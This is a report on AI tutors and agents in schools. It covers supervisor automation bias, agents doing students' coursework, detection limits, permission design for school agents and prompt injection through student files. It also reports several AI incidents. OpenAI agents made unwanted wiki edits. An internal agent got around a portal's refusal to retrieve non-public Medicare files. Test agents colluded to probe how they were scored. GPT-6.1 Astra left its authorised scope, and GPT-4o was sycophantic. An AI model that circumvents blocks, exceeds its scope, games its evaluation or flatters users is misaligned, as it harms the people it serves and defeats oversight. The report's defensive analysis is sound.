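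A supplier can avoid this by basing the dashboard on something other than the tutor's assessment. Eedi's dashboard uses students' answers to multiple-choice questions, where each wrong option matches a particular misconception. It can show a teacher that six students share a misunderstanding without relying on what a language model wrote to them. But this kind of dashboard doesn't show whether a tutor was rude or gave the solution away, so it can't replace reading some of the conversations.

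### Why supervisors stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency of supervisors to accept a machine's output without checking it. In a 1999 laboratory experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer aid. When the aid did not flag a problem, its users missed it more often than people without an aid. Some also followed the aid's instructions when their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

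Supervisors will probably pay less attention as AI tutors improve, just as students have little reason to keep checking a tutor that is rarely wrong. At LearnLM's error rate in the trial, a supervisor who reads 330 drafts an hour would see a factual error about once every two hours. The trial's human tutors had another reason to stay alert, because about a quarter of the drafts needed some change, usually to pace or tone. If the next version of the model fixes those faults, supervisors may read less closely and miss more of the remaining errors.

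Tutors came to like the drafts. Their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 over the trial, and one said she was disappointed when she got a session without suggestions. Their growing comfort could be justified trust in a good model or the beginning of complacency. The trial doesn't show which, because nobody planted errors to test whether tutors would still catch them in the seventh week.

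There is little direct evidence from teachers. *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in mathematics problems written by language models. The teachers may have trusted the models too much, or the mistakes may have been hard to see. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving teachers identical flawed problems and telling half the teachers that a trainee wrote them and the other half that an AI did. If the teachers who believed an AI was the author found fewer mistakes, the cause would be misplaced trust.

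Several designs might keep supervisors alert, though neither of the two tutoring trials compared them for this purpose:

- The software can insert occasional planted errors and tell the supervisor afterwards whether they caught them, as airport scanners do with images of fictional weapons. It has to block those messages from reaching a student.
- A supervisor can note what is wrong with the student's reasoning before seeing the AI's draft. This gives them something to compare it with, but uses up much of the time that the draft was meant to save.
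- The supplier can cap the number of conversations at, say, three, so that a supervisor doesn't have to choose between reading carefully and leaving a student waiting.
- The screen can highlight numbers and factual claims, and ask for a separate confirmation of those.

Planted errors look the most promising because they also measure what share of faults a school's staff notice. The school could plant them safely in logs of past sessions, where no student is waiting for a reply.

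### What teachers notice that suppliers miss

For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators, as well as people at six education technology companies, between November 2023 and February 2024. The companies were mainly working on faults that can be seen in the model's output alone, such as toxic language, invented facts and leaks of personal data. Their safeguards included filters, internal moderators and, at two companies, chat logs that teachers could read.

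Educators mentioned those faults too but often felt able to deal with them. One noticed that an AI tool failed to generate content about non-white people, and discussed the bias with the class when students used it. Others checked material before handing it out. Educators were less confident when students used the tools alone. One teacher described students finding a misconception on ChatGPT at home and believing it because "the computer said it".

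Only the educators worried that the tools would hold back students' social development, add to teachers' work, reduce teachers' control over their classrooms and widen inequality between schools. They also complained that the tools did not use the vocabulary and methods of their curriculum. A supplier could read every message and still miss this problem, because a correct explanation can confuse a student who learned a different method in class.

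Six companies are too few to represent the industry, and the educators interviewed described what they believed they could catch, though they may catch less. Harvey and colleagues recommend that suppliers let educators choose how much they oversee. That seems sensible, but educators who choose more oversight also take on more of the extra work they were worried about.

Walkington and colleagues measured some of that work. Seven American mathematics teachers used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to rewrite textbook problems around their seventh-graders' interests. The teachers used 558 prompts to produce 143 problems and spent an average of about four minutes on each problem.

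Many of their corrections depended on knowing how the world works or what their students were like. They objected to problems with half a coin, a driver who broke the speed limit and a shopping list that included curtain rods. They also intervened when the model produced a problem about tracking someone's weight, which could upset some twelve-year-olds even though the arithmetic was fine. Aniefuna's *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* gives another example from Walkington's research, in which the chatbot suggested Minecraft, a game made of square blocks, for a lesson on radius and diameter.

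Students were poor substitutes for teachers in this checking. When asked whether anything in a problem was inaccurate, they identified something unrealistic about the situation in only 13 of 446 responses and questioned the numbers in 5. The teachers had already removed many of the faults, so there was less to find, but the students also paid more attention to whether they liked the celebrity or the brand than to accuracy.

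The teachers may have been more careful than usual because two researchers watched them and asked them to explain their decisions. Walkington and colleagues warn that putting a teacher in the loop doesn't guarantee that the teacher will check the output, or check it effectively. They also suggest that teachers may be less critical when they think the AI knows more than they do about a topic, such as video games.

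The time required limits how far the checked material can be personalized. At four minutes per problem, one alternative version of a ten-problem assignment takes 40 minutes, and a separate version for each of 30 students would take 20 hours. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem but found even that impractical. In EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom*, Walkington says the effort of adapting the output hasn't shrunk in three years, even with training.

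## AI agents that act in school systems

A teacher who approves an AI tutor's drafts can stop a bad one before a student reads it. An AI agent also takes actions through software tools, so it can cause harm before anyone has read its output. If a tutor accepts X = 24 as the solution to X + 4 = 20, the student can still doubt it. An agent that made the same mistake while marking could enter full marks in the gradebook, and the school's software might notify the parents a minute later.

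### How a request becomes an action

An agent built on a language model still only produces text. The supplier gives the model a list of tools, such as one that finds missing assignments and one that sends a message. When the model writes the name of a tool and fills in the details, ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, and this repeats until it writes that the task is finished.

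Small error rates add up over an agent's steps, as they do over a tutor's replies. If each step had an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the agent would complete a 20-step task without a mistake 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). A student may object to a tutor's mistake before the next reply, but an agent usually takes its next step at once. Some mistakes, such as opening the wrong page and going back, are harmless, but others, such as sending a message to the wrong family, are not.

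### Agents that learning platforms offer to staff

Many schools and colleges post assignments, collect work and record marks on a learning management system such as Canvas. Canvas's maker, Instructure (2025), announced an agent that could extend deadlines from a single prompt and coordinate actions across other companies' products. Administrators got it first, in early 2026, and Instructure (2026) formally launched it as IgniteAI Agent in the United States and Latin America on 12 March. It can create and organise course modules or change all the due dates in a course from one request.

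Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas* says that IgniteAI Agent works through more than 500 of Canvas's APIs, the interfaces that let one program give commands to another. Instructure offers the agent to schools as well as colleges. AI Productivity's *Canvas Launches IgniteAI Agent for Faculty, Deliberately Blocks AI Grading* reports that the company keeps the agent from grading and questions whether that limit will last. Because the article is a secondary source, a school should confirm the limit with Instructure before relying on it.

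According to Instructure's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent availability for admins*, educators can enable the agent only with an administrator's permission, and institutions can try it in one department or course first. But permission to use an agent doesn't settle what the agent may do. For example, a teacher might need it to move a deadline but never to contact a family.

Instructure says educators stay in charge and promises "secure, transparent action". Its product announcement does not explain which actions need approval, whether a teacher can undo them, what the log records or how to stop the agent halfway through a task. Instructure may have good answers to all of these questions, and a school should get them in writing before it enables the Canvas agent.

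### Browser agents that complete coursework

Students can also use agents that no school has approved. A browser such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's Atlas can read a page, click and type on the user's behalf. If a student is logged in to a learning platform or gives the agent a password, the agent can do most of what the student can do there.

Soon after AI agents appeared, educators tested whether they could do coursework. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes how David Wiley had OpenAI's agent log in to Canvas, check the to-do list, take a quiz and write a short submission. Tim Mousel showed that a similar tool could find and complete assignments that were due. These demonstrations show that agents can do coursework, but not how often they succeed or how many students use them.

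The companies that make AI agents have not tried very hard to discourage students from using them to do homework. According to *Ai agents cheating school students*, a Verge article from November 2025, Perplexity's chief executive reposted a video of the company's agent doing someone's homework and commented "Absolutely don't do this", although the company's own advertisements showed the same use.

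In February 2026, Companion.AI began offering Einstein, an agent made to do students' coursework. The company claimed that Einstein logged in to Canvas every day, watched lectures, wrote papers, joined discussions and submitted homework before the deadline. Futurism's *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas* could not establish whether this was true. Companion.AI's founder, Advait Paliwal, argued that education would have to adapt to AI as it had to calculators. The comparison is weak, because a student with a calculator still has to know about the assignment, and a student using Einstein as advertised would not.

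By August, newspapers were treating the problem as established. Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students' online courses* summarises a New York Times investigation that found students could hand an entire online course to an agent. When the reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write papers for students, none refused.

Agents also undermine oversight of AI tutors. If an agent completes a student's exercises, the tutor adapts its lessons to the agent's answers. The teacher's dashboard then lists the student as having mastered linear equations, even if the student never opened the lesson.

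### What platforms can detect or block

Blackboard, a competitor of Canvas, states in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) that neither it nor any other platform can reliably detect an AI agent, much less block one. The agent uses the student's account, fills in forms and clicks buttons, so most of its activity looks like the student's own.

Instructure, which makes Canvas, told The Verge that it would never be able to disallow agents completely. *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), by CVC, an online education body for California's community colleges, said that Canvas's tools were not equipped to identify or block agents. Carleton University's *November Spotlight on AI in Teaching and Learning* says the same of Brightspace, another widely used platform. These admissions are believable, because a platform gains little by telling customers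 that it can't protect their quizzes. But they also shift responsibility to the companies that make the agents.

Independent tests of detection come from outside education. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested four classifiers that use behaviour on a web page to predict whether the user is human. Three of them misclassified 30, 34.5 and 39.1 percent of AI agents as human. The fourth caught every agent, but it relied on incidental features of those agents' behaviour, so it could easily fail on the next version of the agents.

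False alarms matter here, as they do with distress alerts. If agents submitted 50 of 1,000 quizzes, a detector that caught 70 percent of them but wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest (an invented figure) would flag 35 quizzes by agents and 19 by honest students. About one accusation in three would be false.

Asking agents to stop works better than one might expect. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) had three browser agents attempt an online survey 30 times each, first on an ordinary page and then on one with added instructions for respondents.

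| Agent | Ordinary page | Page with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 21 of 30 completed | 7 of 30 completed |
| Claude | 17 of 30 completed | 0 of 30 completed |
| Gemini | 0 of 30 completed | 0 of 30 completed |

Even when Perplexity's agent finished the second version, it always chose the answer saying that it couldn't guarantee not to use AI. A teacher could add a similar notice to a quiz in a minute. But the experiment used surveys, so it is unknown whether the notice would stop an agent whose user wants a grade. Each new version of an agent may also respond differently.

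Blackboard wants developers to adopt HTTP Message Signatures, a proposed technical standard under which an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every request it sends. A platform could check the signature and tell the school that an agent was at work. An unsigned request could still come from either a person or an agent whose developer had not cooperated. According to Digital Trends, AI companies have resisted requests to make their agents identify themselves, citing privacy and security. Anna Mills, an English professor who has documented these agents, told 404 Media in *What's the point of school when AI can do your homework* that labelling bots would be an ongoing project, like cybersecurity.

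Blackboard says institutions can truly prevent the use of AI agents only where they control the network or the device. Many schools control both during lessons, which gives them an advantage over universities, but they lose that control when a student does homework on a family laptop. Supervised exams avoid the problem, but CVC warns that returning to handwritten or in-person exams would be hardest on working adults, students with disabilities and others who depend on online courses. The University of Missouri System suggests asking students to record themselves explaining, in under five minutes, how they worked through a problem. A teacher of several large classes could watch a few of these recordings each week, but probably not all of them.

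### Limits that hold when the model is wrong

A school has much more control over an agent it installs itself. The most useful control is to limit the agent's tools. An agent that works through a teacher's account can often do anything the teacher can, which may include opening notes about a student's health. But to follow up on missing homework, it only needs to read one class's submission record and draft messages.

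Ordinary software should enforce that limit, because a system prompt can only make a breach less likely. An agent with no tool for opening health notes cannot open them, whatever text the model generates.

The software should wait for a person's approval before taking a consequential action. For a message, the approval screen has to show the exact recipients and text, and the approval should lapse if the agent adds a recipient or rewrites the message. Asking for approval at every trivial step would be worse than asking at a few well-chosen ones, because the teacher would soon approve every request without checking it, a result of automation bias.

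Some actions are easier to reverse than others. A teacher can restore a due date in seconds, although some students may already have planned around the wrong one. Nobody can unsend a message, but the software can hold it for ten minutes before sending it so that the teacher can cancel it.

The action log should record the original request, each action, any value the agent changed and the person who approved it. It should also record the agent's actions under the agent's own name. If they appear as the teacher's, the school can't tell whether an error came from a software fault or the teacher's carelessness, and the teacher can't prove which it was.

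A stop control has to work even when the agent doesn't respond to it. It should cut off the agent's access and cancel its pending actions instead of asking the model to stop. An agent that sends one message a second would send 300 in the five minutes a teacher might take to notice a problem and find the button. A cap of, say, 40 messages per task would limit the damage before the teacher could stop the agent.

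### An agent asked to chase missing homework

Suppose a teacher types "Chase the missing homework for 8B". The submission record shows nothing from 7 of the 30 students.

| Step | What the agent may do | Where a person must confirm | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the homework | Propose Friday's algebra sheet | The teacher, if more than one assignment fits | Nothing has changed yet |
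| List students with no submission | Read the record for that class | The teacher removes exceptions | Nothing has changed yet |
| Write reminders | Save drafts | No confirmation needed | The teacher deletes them |
| Send reminders to students | Send after approval | The teacher approves the names and text together | The teacher can cancel only during the delay |
| Contact parents | Draft only | The teacher approves each family; the safeguarding lead decides if there is a contact restriction | The school can apologise but not undo it |
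| Enter a zero or a penalty | Nothing, because it has no tool for this | The teacher enters it by hand | The teacher can correct it, though parents may have seen it |

The software's list of seven students with missing work matches the submission record, but the record is incomplete. One student handed in the work on paper and another is in hospital. The teacher removes both and approves reminders to the other five. Just before sending them, the software checks the record again in case someone has uploaded the work since. It may drop a student from the list without approval, but the teacher has to approve the list again before it can add one.

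"Chase" could also mean contacting parents. The agent should ask the teacher instead of guessing, and the teacher's approval of the five reminders should not count as approval to write home. A message home could endanger one of the five students, just as a distress alert sent to the wrong parent can. The school's software should store such restrictions as rules the agent cannot override, because a tired teacher may forget them.

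This arrangement still saves the teacher time, because the agent does the searching and drafting, and the teacher makes two or three decisions that depend on knowing the students.

### When a student's file contains an instruction

An agent working for a teacher might open a student's submission to check that the file isn't blank. The software then adds the student's text to the same input as the teacher's request, and a language model can't reliably tell the two apart. If a sentence in the file reads like an instruction, the model may act on it. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for deliberate attempts to cause this. The University of Missouri System warns that an agent may follow hidden instructions in an email or on a web page.

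An agent may act on a student's text even when the student meant no harm. A student might end an essay by asking the teacher to "please send this to my mum", and an agent with a messaging tool could treat the request as a task.

The survey experiment shows how strongly such text can influence an agent. Claude's agent abandoned its user's task because a survey page, which the user had not written, discouraged AI use. Few people would object to an agent obeying such a page, but the same tendency is dangerous when instructions come from someone with no right to give them.

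*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) proposes INTACT, a defence for browser agents. It tracks which program created or changed each part of a web page and marks third-party content. Before the agent acts, INTACT checks whether the user's request justifies the action and whether the web's security boundaries permit it. A school system could apply the same principle by recording who wrote each text that the agent reads. The agent could then use a student's essay in a summary, but nothing in the essay could authorise the agent to send a message.

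For the homework task, the agent doesn't need to open any student's work, because the submission record already shows whether a file exists.

### How OpenAI lost control of its own agents

In 2026, several of OpenAI's agents acted on other people's systems in ways the company had not intended. People took days to weeks to notice.

| Incident | When the agents acted | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
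| Small public wikis | From 11 May | A human moderator, on 2 June |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review, by 12 August |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |

A report on the wikis, summarised by the programmer Simon Willison, attributes the edits to OpenAI's agents. After the moderator's first clean-up, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week and began saving copies of pages that a moderator was deleting. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down, but resumed briefly in July.

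The Medicare incident began with a harmless request to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the portal refused it some information, it got around the block and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also reports that the portal was an old system due to be replaced by a better-protected one.

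The delays were more troubling than the damage. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for security tip-offs. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

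The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, involved far more agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated in a security test had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI caught a related problem earlier, in internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and OpenAI shelved its planned October release, Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal. Testing worked as it should in this case, because the company found the fault before the public had the model.

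### What the incidents mean for schools

None of this shows that a school's agent is likely to break into a government website. The agents involved were highly capable, and most were in tests or internal research runs, some without the protections of a finished product. A tutor with no tools can't open a record or message a parent, whatever it writes, and an agent that can only arrange course modules has few ways to cause serious trouble.

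Two lessons probably do apply to schools. The Medicare agent looked for another route when it was refused, so a school shouldn't rely on an agent to respect a limit that the software doesn't enforce. A school also may not detect a breach itself. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, which few schools can match, and it still learned of the breach from OpenAI. A school would hear quickly about a strange message to 200 parents, because some of them would phone. If an agent read confidential notes and changed nothing, the school might never find out.

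The comparison is closest for the browser agents that students and staff bring with them. These general-purpose tools have access to a real account, and the school has no say in how their developers limit them. The University of Missouri System tells staff not to open Canvas with an unapproved agent, partly because it might collect restricted information such as the class roster.

There are no good figures on how often AI agents take unintended actions in schools. Campus Technology's *Unexpected AI Agent Activity Reported by Nearly Half of Organizations* (2026) reports a survey of organisations in general, in which nearly half of security and technology professionals confirmed or suspected an unintended action by an AI agent in the past year. Salt Security, which sells protection against such problems, ran the survey.

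There is even less evidence from education. The University of Missouri System repeats a claim that Comet logged in to Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked, but it gives no date, institution or source, so the claim is hearsay. Still, few reports from schools would be weak evidence that incidents are rare, because records would normally show a mark entered by a browser agent in a teacher's account as the teacher's own.

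## Correcting or withdrawing a tutor after deployment

When an operator finds a fault in an AI tutor that students are already using, the fixes available depend on who the operator is. A report of the fault may have to pass through several organisations before it reaches one that can repair it.

### One wrong answer on its way to the developer

Suppose a teacher sees an AI tutor accept X = 24 as the solution to X + 4 = 20. After correcting the student, the teacher has to report the error so the supplier can fix it for other schools too.

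| Who has the report | What they can do | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Correct the student, end the session, send a report | The teacher has no time to copy the conversation, or doesn't know where to send it |
| School or district | Turn off the feature, look for similar complaints, contact the supplier | Nobody has the job of following it up, or staff are unsure whether they may share a child's messages |
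| Supplier | Change the prompt, add a check, return to an earlier version | Engineers can't reproduce the error |
| Model developer | Change the model | One algebra mistake competes with complaints from every other customer |

If each of these four people or organisations acted on 60 percent of the reports they received, only 13 percent of the original reports would lead to a change in the model (0.6⁴).

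The supplier may understandably give up trying to reproduce an error that appears only occasionally. If the tutor wrongly accepts X = 24 only 2 percent of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 67 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98²⁰). The engineer would need about 150 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. A report that includes the whole conversation and the model version makes the search much shorter, because the mistake may depend on something the student wrote six messages earlier.

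The supplier can correct this error without waiting for a better model. Ordinary software can substitute 24 into the equation, get 28 instead of 20, and block any draft reply that accepts 24 as the answer. This works for equations but not for most word problems, where the software has no equation to check. Adding a sentence to the system prompt would cover more subjects, but less reliably.

None of these repairs helps students who have already learned the wrong step. The supplier can search its logs for similar replies and tell each school which students received them, so teachers can reteach the step. This requires keeping the logs, which is a reason not to delete children's conversations within days, even though privacy is a good reason to do so.

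### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An AI tutor can also get worse when its supplier has changed nothing, because the underlying model can change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to restrain the model. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

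OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to the company's account, published that May, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The company thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause.

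OpenAI was able to correct the model quickly, in four days, because it controlled the model, still had the old version, and heard complaints from a huge number of users at once. A small supplier whose algebra tutor had begun to accept more wrong answers would have had far weaker evidence and might have blamed its own last prompt change.

The update went to ChatGPT, so students who used ChatGPT directly got it immediately. OpenAI also sells dated versions of its models, which stay the same until the customer switches. A supplier whose tutor ran on a dated version of GPT-4o would have avoided the problem. Using a dated version is the simplest protection against changes by the developer, but it is temporary, because developers retire old versions and the supplier must then switch by the developer's deadline. Until the supplier switches, the tutor also keeps the old version's faults.

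Before moving to a new version, the supplier can run the same tests on both versions, as England already expects suppliers to do. If 200 simulated students each defend a wrong answer, and the old version accepts the wrong answer from 4 of them and the new one from 16, the difference is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.006). With only 50 students, the same rates would mean 1 failure against 4, a difference that could easily be chance. The supplier should also add every error that a school reports to the tests, so that it rechecks cases such as X = 24 whenever the model or the prompt changes.

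The supplier can then release the new version in stages. If a tutor has 100,000 students and a bad version takes four days to withdraw, releasing it to 1 percent of them first exposes only 1,000 in that time. But OpenAI tested its update on some users first, and their reaction was misleading because people tend to enjoy flattery. A supplier that relied on students' ratings could easily make the same mistake. It would learn more by counting how often each version accepts wrong answers.

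### AllHere and "Ed" in Los Angeles

All of this depends on the supplier still having staff. Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest school district in the United States, had to deal with a supplier that had lost most of its staff.

In February 2023, the district invited companies to build a chatbot called Ed. Education Week reports that Ed was supposed to answer questions about topics such as bus schedules and tests, improve academic skills, support students' social and emotional development and raise attendance. The district awarded a contract worth up to $6 million over five years to AllHere, a Boston company best known for text messages that encouraged attendance. The plan promised human moderators.

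About 1,000 students tried Ed in a pilot. In March 2024, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho unveiled it as a "game changer", and the district opened it to another 55,000 students. It planned to include everyone by the start of the next school year. A fault that affects one student in 5,000 would have had only an 18 percent chance of appearing in the pilot, but would affect about 11 of the next 55,000 students. At Georgia Tech, by contrast, Ashok Goel's team had worked on a teaching chatbot called Jill Watson for about eight years and used it in only 60 or 70 of roughly 3,000 classes. Few companies could afford to expand that slowly, but they could still expand much more slowly than the district planned to.

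The Los Angeles school district's chatbot, Ed, lasted about three months. AllHere, the company behind it, furloughed most of its staff, and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district turned the chatbot off, though parts of the wider platform stayed up. The district had paid $3 million, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search*, and AllHere went bankrupt. The district said that it owned Ed and that whichever company acquired AllHere would continue the service. But owning Ed did not give the district the engineers to run it. Moderators could not have replaced those engineers, because they can read conversations and step in but can't maintain the software.

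A former AllHere software engineer had warned district and state officials that Ed was breaking the district's privacy rules and putting student data at risk. Privacy International's *LA schools investigate problems with AI chatbot* identifies him as Chris Whiteley and reports that he also said the company's practices violated its contract. The district replied that it had closely reviewed the platform throughout development and that AllHere was contractually required to follow the same privacy rules. Neither Whiteley's account nor the district's reply is an independent audit, so his claims remain allegations.

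If he was right, turning Ed off solved only part of the problem, because a district can't take back data already sent to the wrong place. One expert told Education Week that districts should write penalties for misuse of data into their contracts. Such penalties would deter a healthy company, but a district would recover little from a bankrupt one, so it is safer to give the supplier less data. Another expert, Jeremy Roschelle of the nonprofit Digital Promise, guessed in 2024 that only about a third of new companies selling AI products to schools would still exist a year later. Even if his guess was far too pessimistic, a district should decide how it will manage without the supplier before signing a contract.

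The criminal investigations that followed seem to be about money, not about what Ed told students. Federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin in November 2024 with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft. They allege that she exaggerated the company's finances to get millions of dollars from investors.

On 25 February 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters. The school board put him on paid leave two days later, and he resigned on 21 June. News organisations' sources disagree about what the FBI is investigating. The Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho resigns as LAUSD superintendent amid federal investigation* (2026) cites law enforcement sources who link the investigation at least partly to his dealings with a subcontractor that brought the chatbot project to the district. A source quoted in CBS News' *LAUSD Superintendent Alberto Carvalho resigns amid FBI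 investigation* says it concerns alleged kickbacks during his previous job in Miami and has no direct connection to Los Angeles.

The affidavit that would show the FBI's reasons is under seal. Carvalho denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him by July, when the Heritage Foundation commentary *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI* (Butcher and Smith, 2026) reviewed the affair. His resignation is therefore not evidence that Ed was unsafe.

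### New York and Los Angeles withdraw AI from students

By September 2026, the two largest American school districts had decided to keep most of their students from using generative AI (AI that produces text or images on request), including LLM tutors.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | All up to 8th grade; most high school classes | All |
| Reach | Software that students use for school | Devices owned by the district |
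| Duration | The 2026–27 school year | The current school year, until further notice |
| Still allowed | Assistive technology, tools for English learners, career courses and five high school pilots | Lessons about AI; use by teachers |
| Who decided | The mayor and the schools chancellor | Senior administrators, without a board vote |

New York's moratorium on AI up to 8th grade affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that children need human connection and should wrestle with hard problems themselves. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* adds that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased and lets students skip thinking they need to do. The city also prohibits companion chatbots in every grade. Pilots can include at most 50,000 high school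 students, who use approved tools under a trained teacher's direct supervision, some for only 15 or 20 minutes a week.

The Los Angeles school district did not announce its moratorium on student AI use. Board members learned of it on 2 September, at the first meeting of their AI committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026). Administrators had introduced it in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. One member, Kelly Gonez, had believed that older students could still use AI after digital literacy lessons. She did not object to the change, but it was hard for the board to oversee the moratorium before its members knew about it.

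New York had a different problem: working out which products the policy covered. The city flagged 38 previously allowed programs. Chalkbeat obtained the list after more than a month of requests and reported on it in *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list includes Amira, a reading tutor in more than 200 schools, which the city barred because it can't work without AI. It also includes a chatbot that the Education Department had built with Microsoft. A few suppliers switched off their AI features and got permission to continue.

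Other suppliers said the city had made a mistake. HMH, a large curriculum publisher, says none of its listed products have AI that students use, and the translation company Wordly says it doesn't use generative AI at all. The department did not explain how it had classified disputed products. The suppliers have an interest in getting off the list, but officials had also admitted they had little hard data on AI use in the city's schools, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). The city's pre-purchase review wouldn't have helped much, because it covers only data privacy and security. Samuels promises to add checks for bias and for whether a product teaches well.

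A year's pause would be most useful if the city learned from it. A coalition of educators, parents, students and others is to report in April 2027, but without good records of earlier AI use, it will struggle to measure the effect of stopping. The pilots take place only in high schools, so they won't show whether a tutor helps or harms a ten-year-old. The city could have withdrawn the software from randomly chosen schools first and compared them with the rest, but that would have left some children with products it had just judged unacceptable.

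Jean-Claude Brizard, the chief executive of Digital Promise, calls the policy a "knee-jerk reaction" in Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026). He expects wealthier children to learn to use AI anyway and poorer ones to fall behind. He may be right about access, but poorer children will fall behind only if using AI before high school has lasting benefits. The tutoring trials so far have followed students for only weeks, which is too short to show that. New York has also reversed an AI restriction before. It blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release in late 2022, then lifted the block and set up an AI policy office.

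### What a district can't switch off

Google tested the limits of these policies within weeks by announcing that, from early 2027, schools would have no way to turn off AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. It said AI had become an integral part of search. New York's chancellor called the change an ultimatum. Google says it shares the aim of helping students learn, and it is piloting a version of search that prompts them to work through a problem instead of giving the answer immediately.

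Los Angeles then blocked the summaries anyway, using another company's filter. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD blocks Google AI* (2026) reports that the block came a day or two after a committee meeting on 13 November, where two parents showed that students could still open some applications the district meant to block. The district calls the block temporary and won't name the filter company. Board member Nick Melvoin said that sharing details might help Google find a way around the block, and that nobody knew whether it would last "a day, a week or indefinitely". Other districts can't copy the filter while its details are secret, though the secrecy may protect it for a while.

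A block of this kind might have helped in the North Carolina case, where the school had blocked Gemini and ChatGPT but not the AI in Google's search engine, but it wouldn't have stopped students from using AI on a phone. Los Angeles can track a student's AI use on a private device if the student is logged in to a district account, but it has no direct control over that device. Gould (2026) points out in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that New York's teachers have to enforce the rules on homework they didn't see students write. Some of the AI use that the two cities have stopped will probably move to chatbots that no district can correct.

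### Reporting incidents

Parents found the gaps in Los Angeles's blocks, and a former employee warned about AllHere. New York tells families with concerns about AI to contact their school, its leadership team or a local education council. Any of these may handle a complaint well, but a principal doesn't normally see complaints made at other schools.

Some other sectors require companies to report serious problems. American medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report any malfunction that could do so if it happened again. The FDA publishes these reports, so hospitals can learn about problems that others have had. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots can also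 report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a separate system run by NASA, which makes it easier to admit errors that caused no harm.

The closest equivalent in American schools covers data breaches. New York's regulations, for example, require a supplier to tell a school about a breach of student information within seven days. They set no deadline for reporting that a tutor has taught false algebra or mishandled a message about suicide. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems, including some that assess students, to report serious incidents once those rules take effect. But the Act limits that term to events such as death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights, so it probably would not cover a tutor that taught a thousand students a wrong rule.

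A sensible rule would require schools to report failed crisis alerts, dangerous advice and exposed data promptly and individually, and to report ordinary teaching errors as regular totals. Reporting every known mistake individually would be pointless. At the rate of factual errors in the LearnLM trial, one session of 20 replies for each of 450,000 students would produce about 12,000 reports. Schools also couldn't simply copy the rules for aviation, because most students don't notice a tutor's errors, whereas a plane crash is hard to miss.

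The deadline for serious cases should be much shorter than the FDA's 30 days. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after documenting it, and might still have met that deadline.

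## Safety assurance before an AI tutor reaches students

Safety assurance means showing, before release, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Incident reports and repairs come too late for the first students who encounter a fault. Governments differ a lot in what they ask suppliers to show and in whether anyone checks it. England has one of the most detailed lists of requirements, though so far it is only guidance.

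### What England's standards ask for

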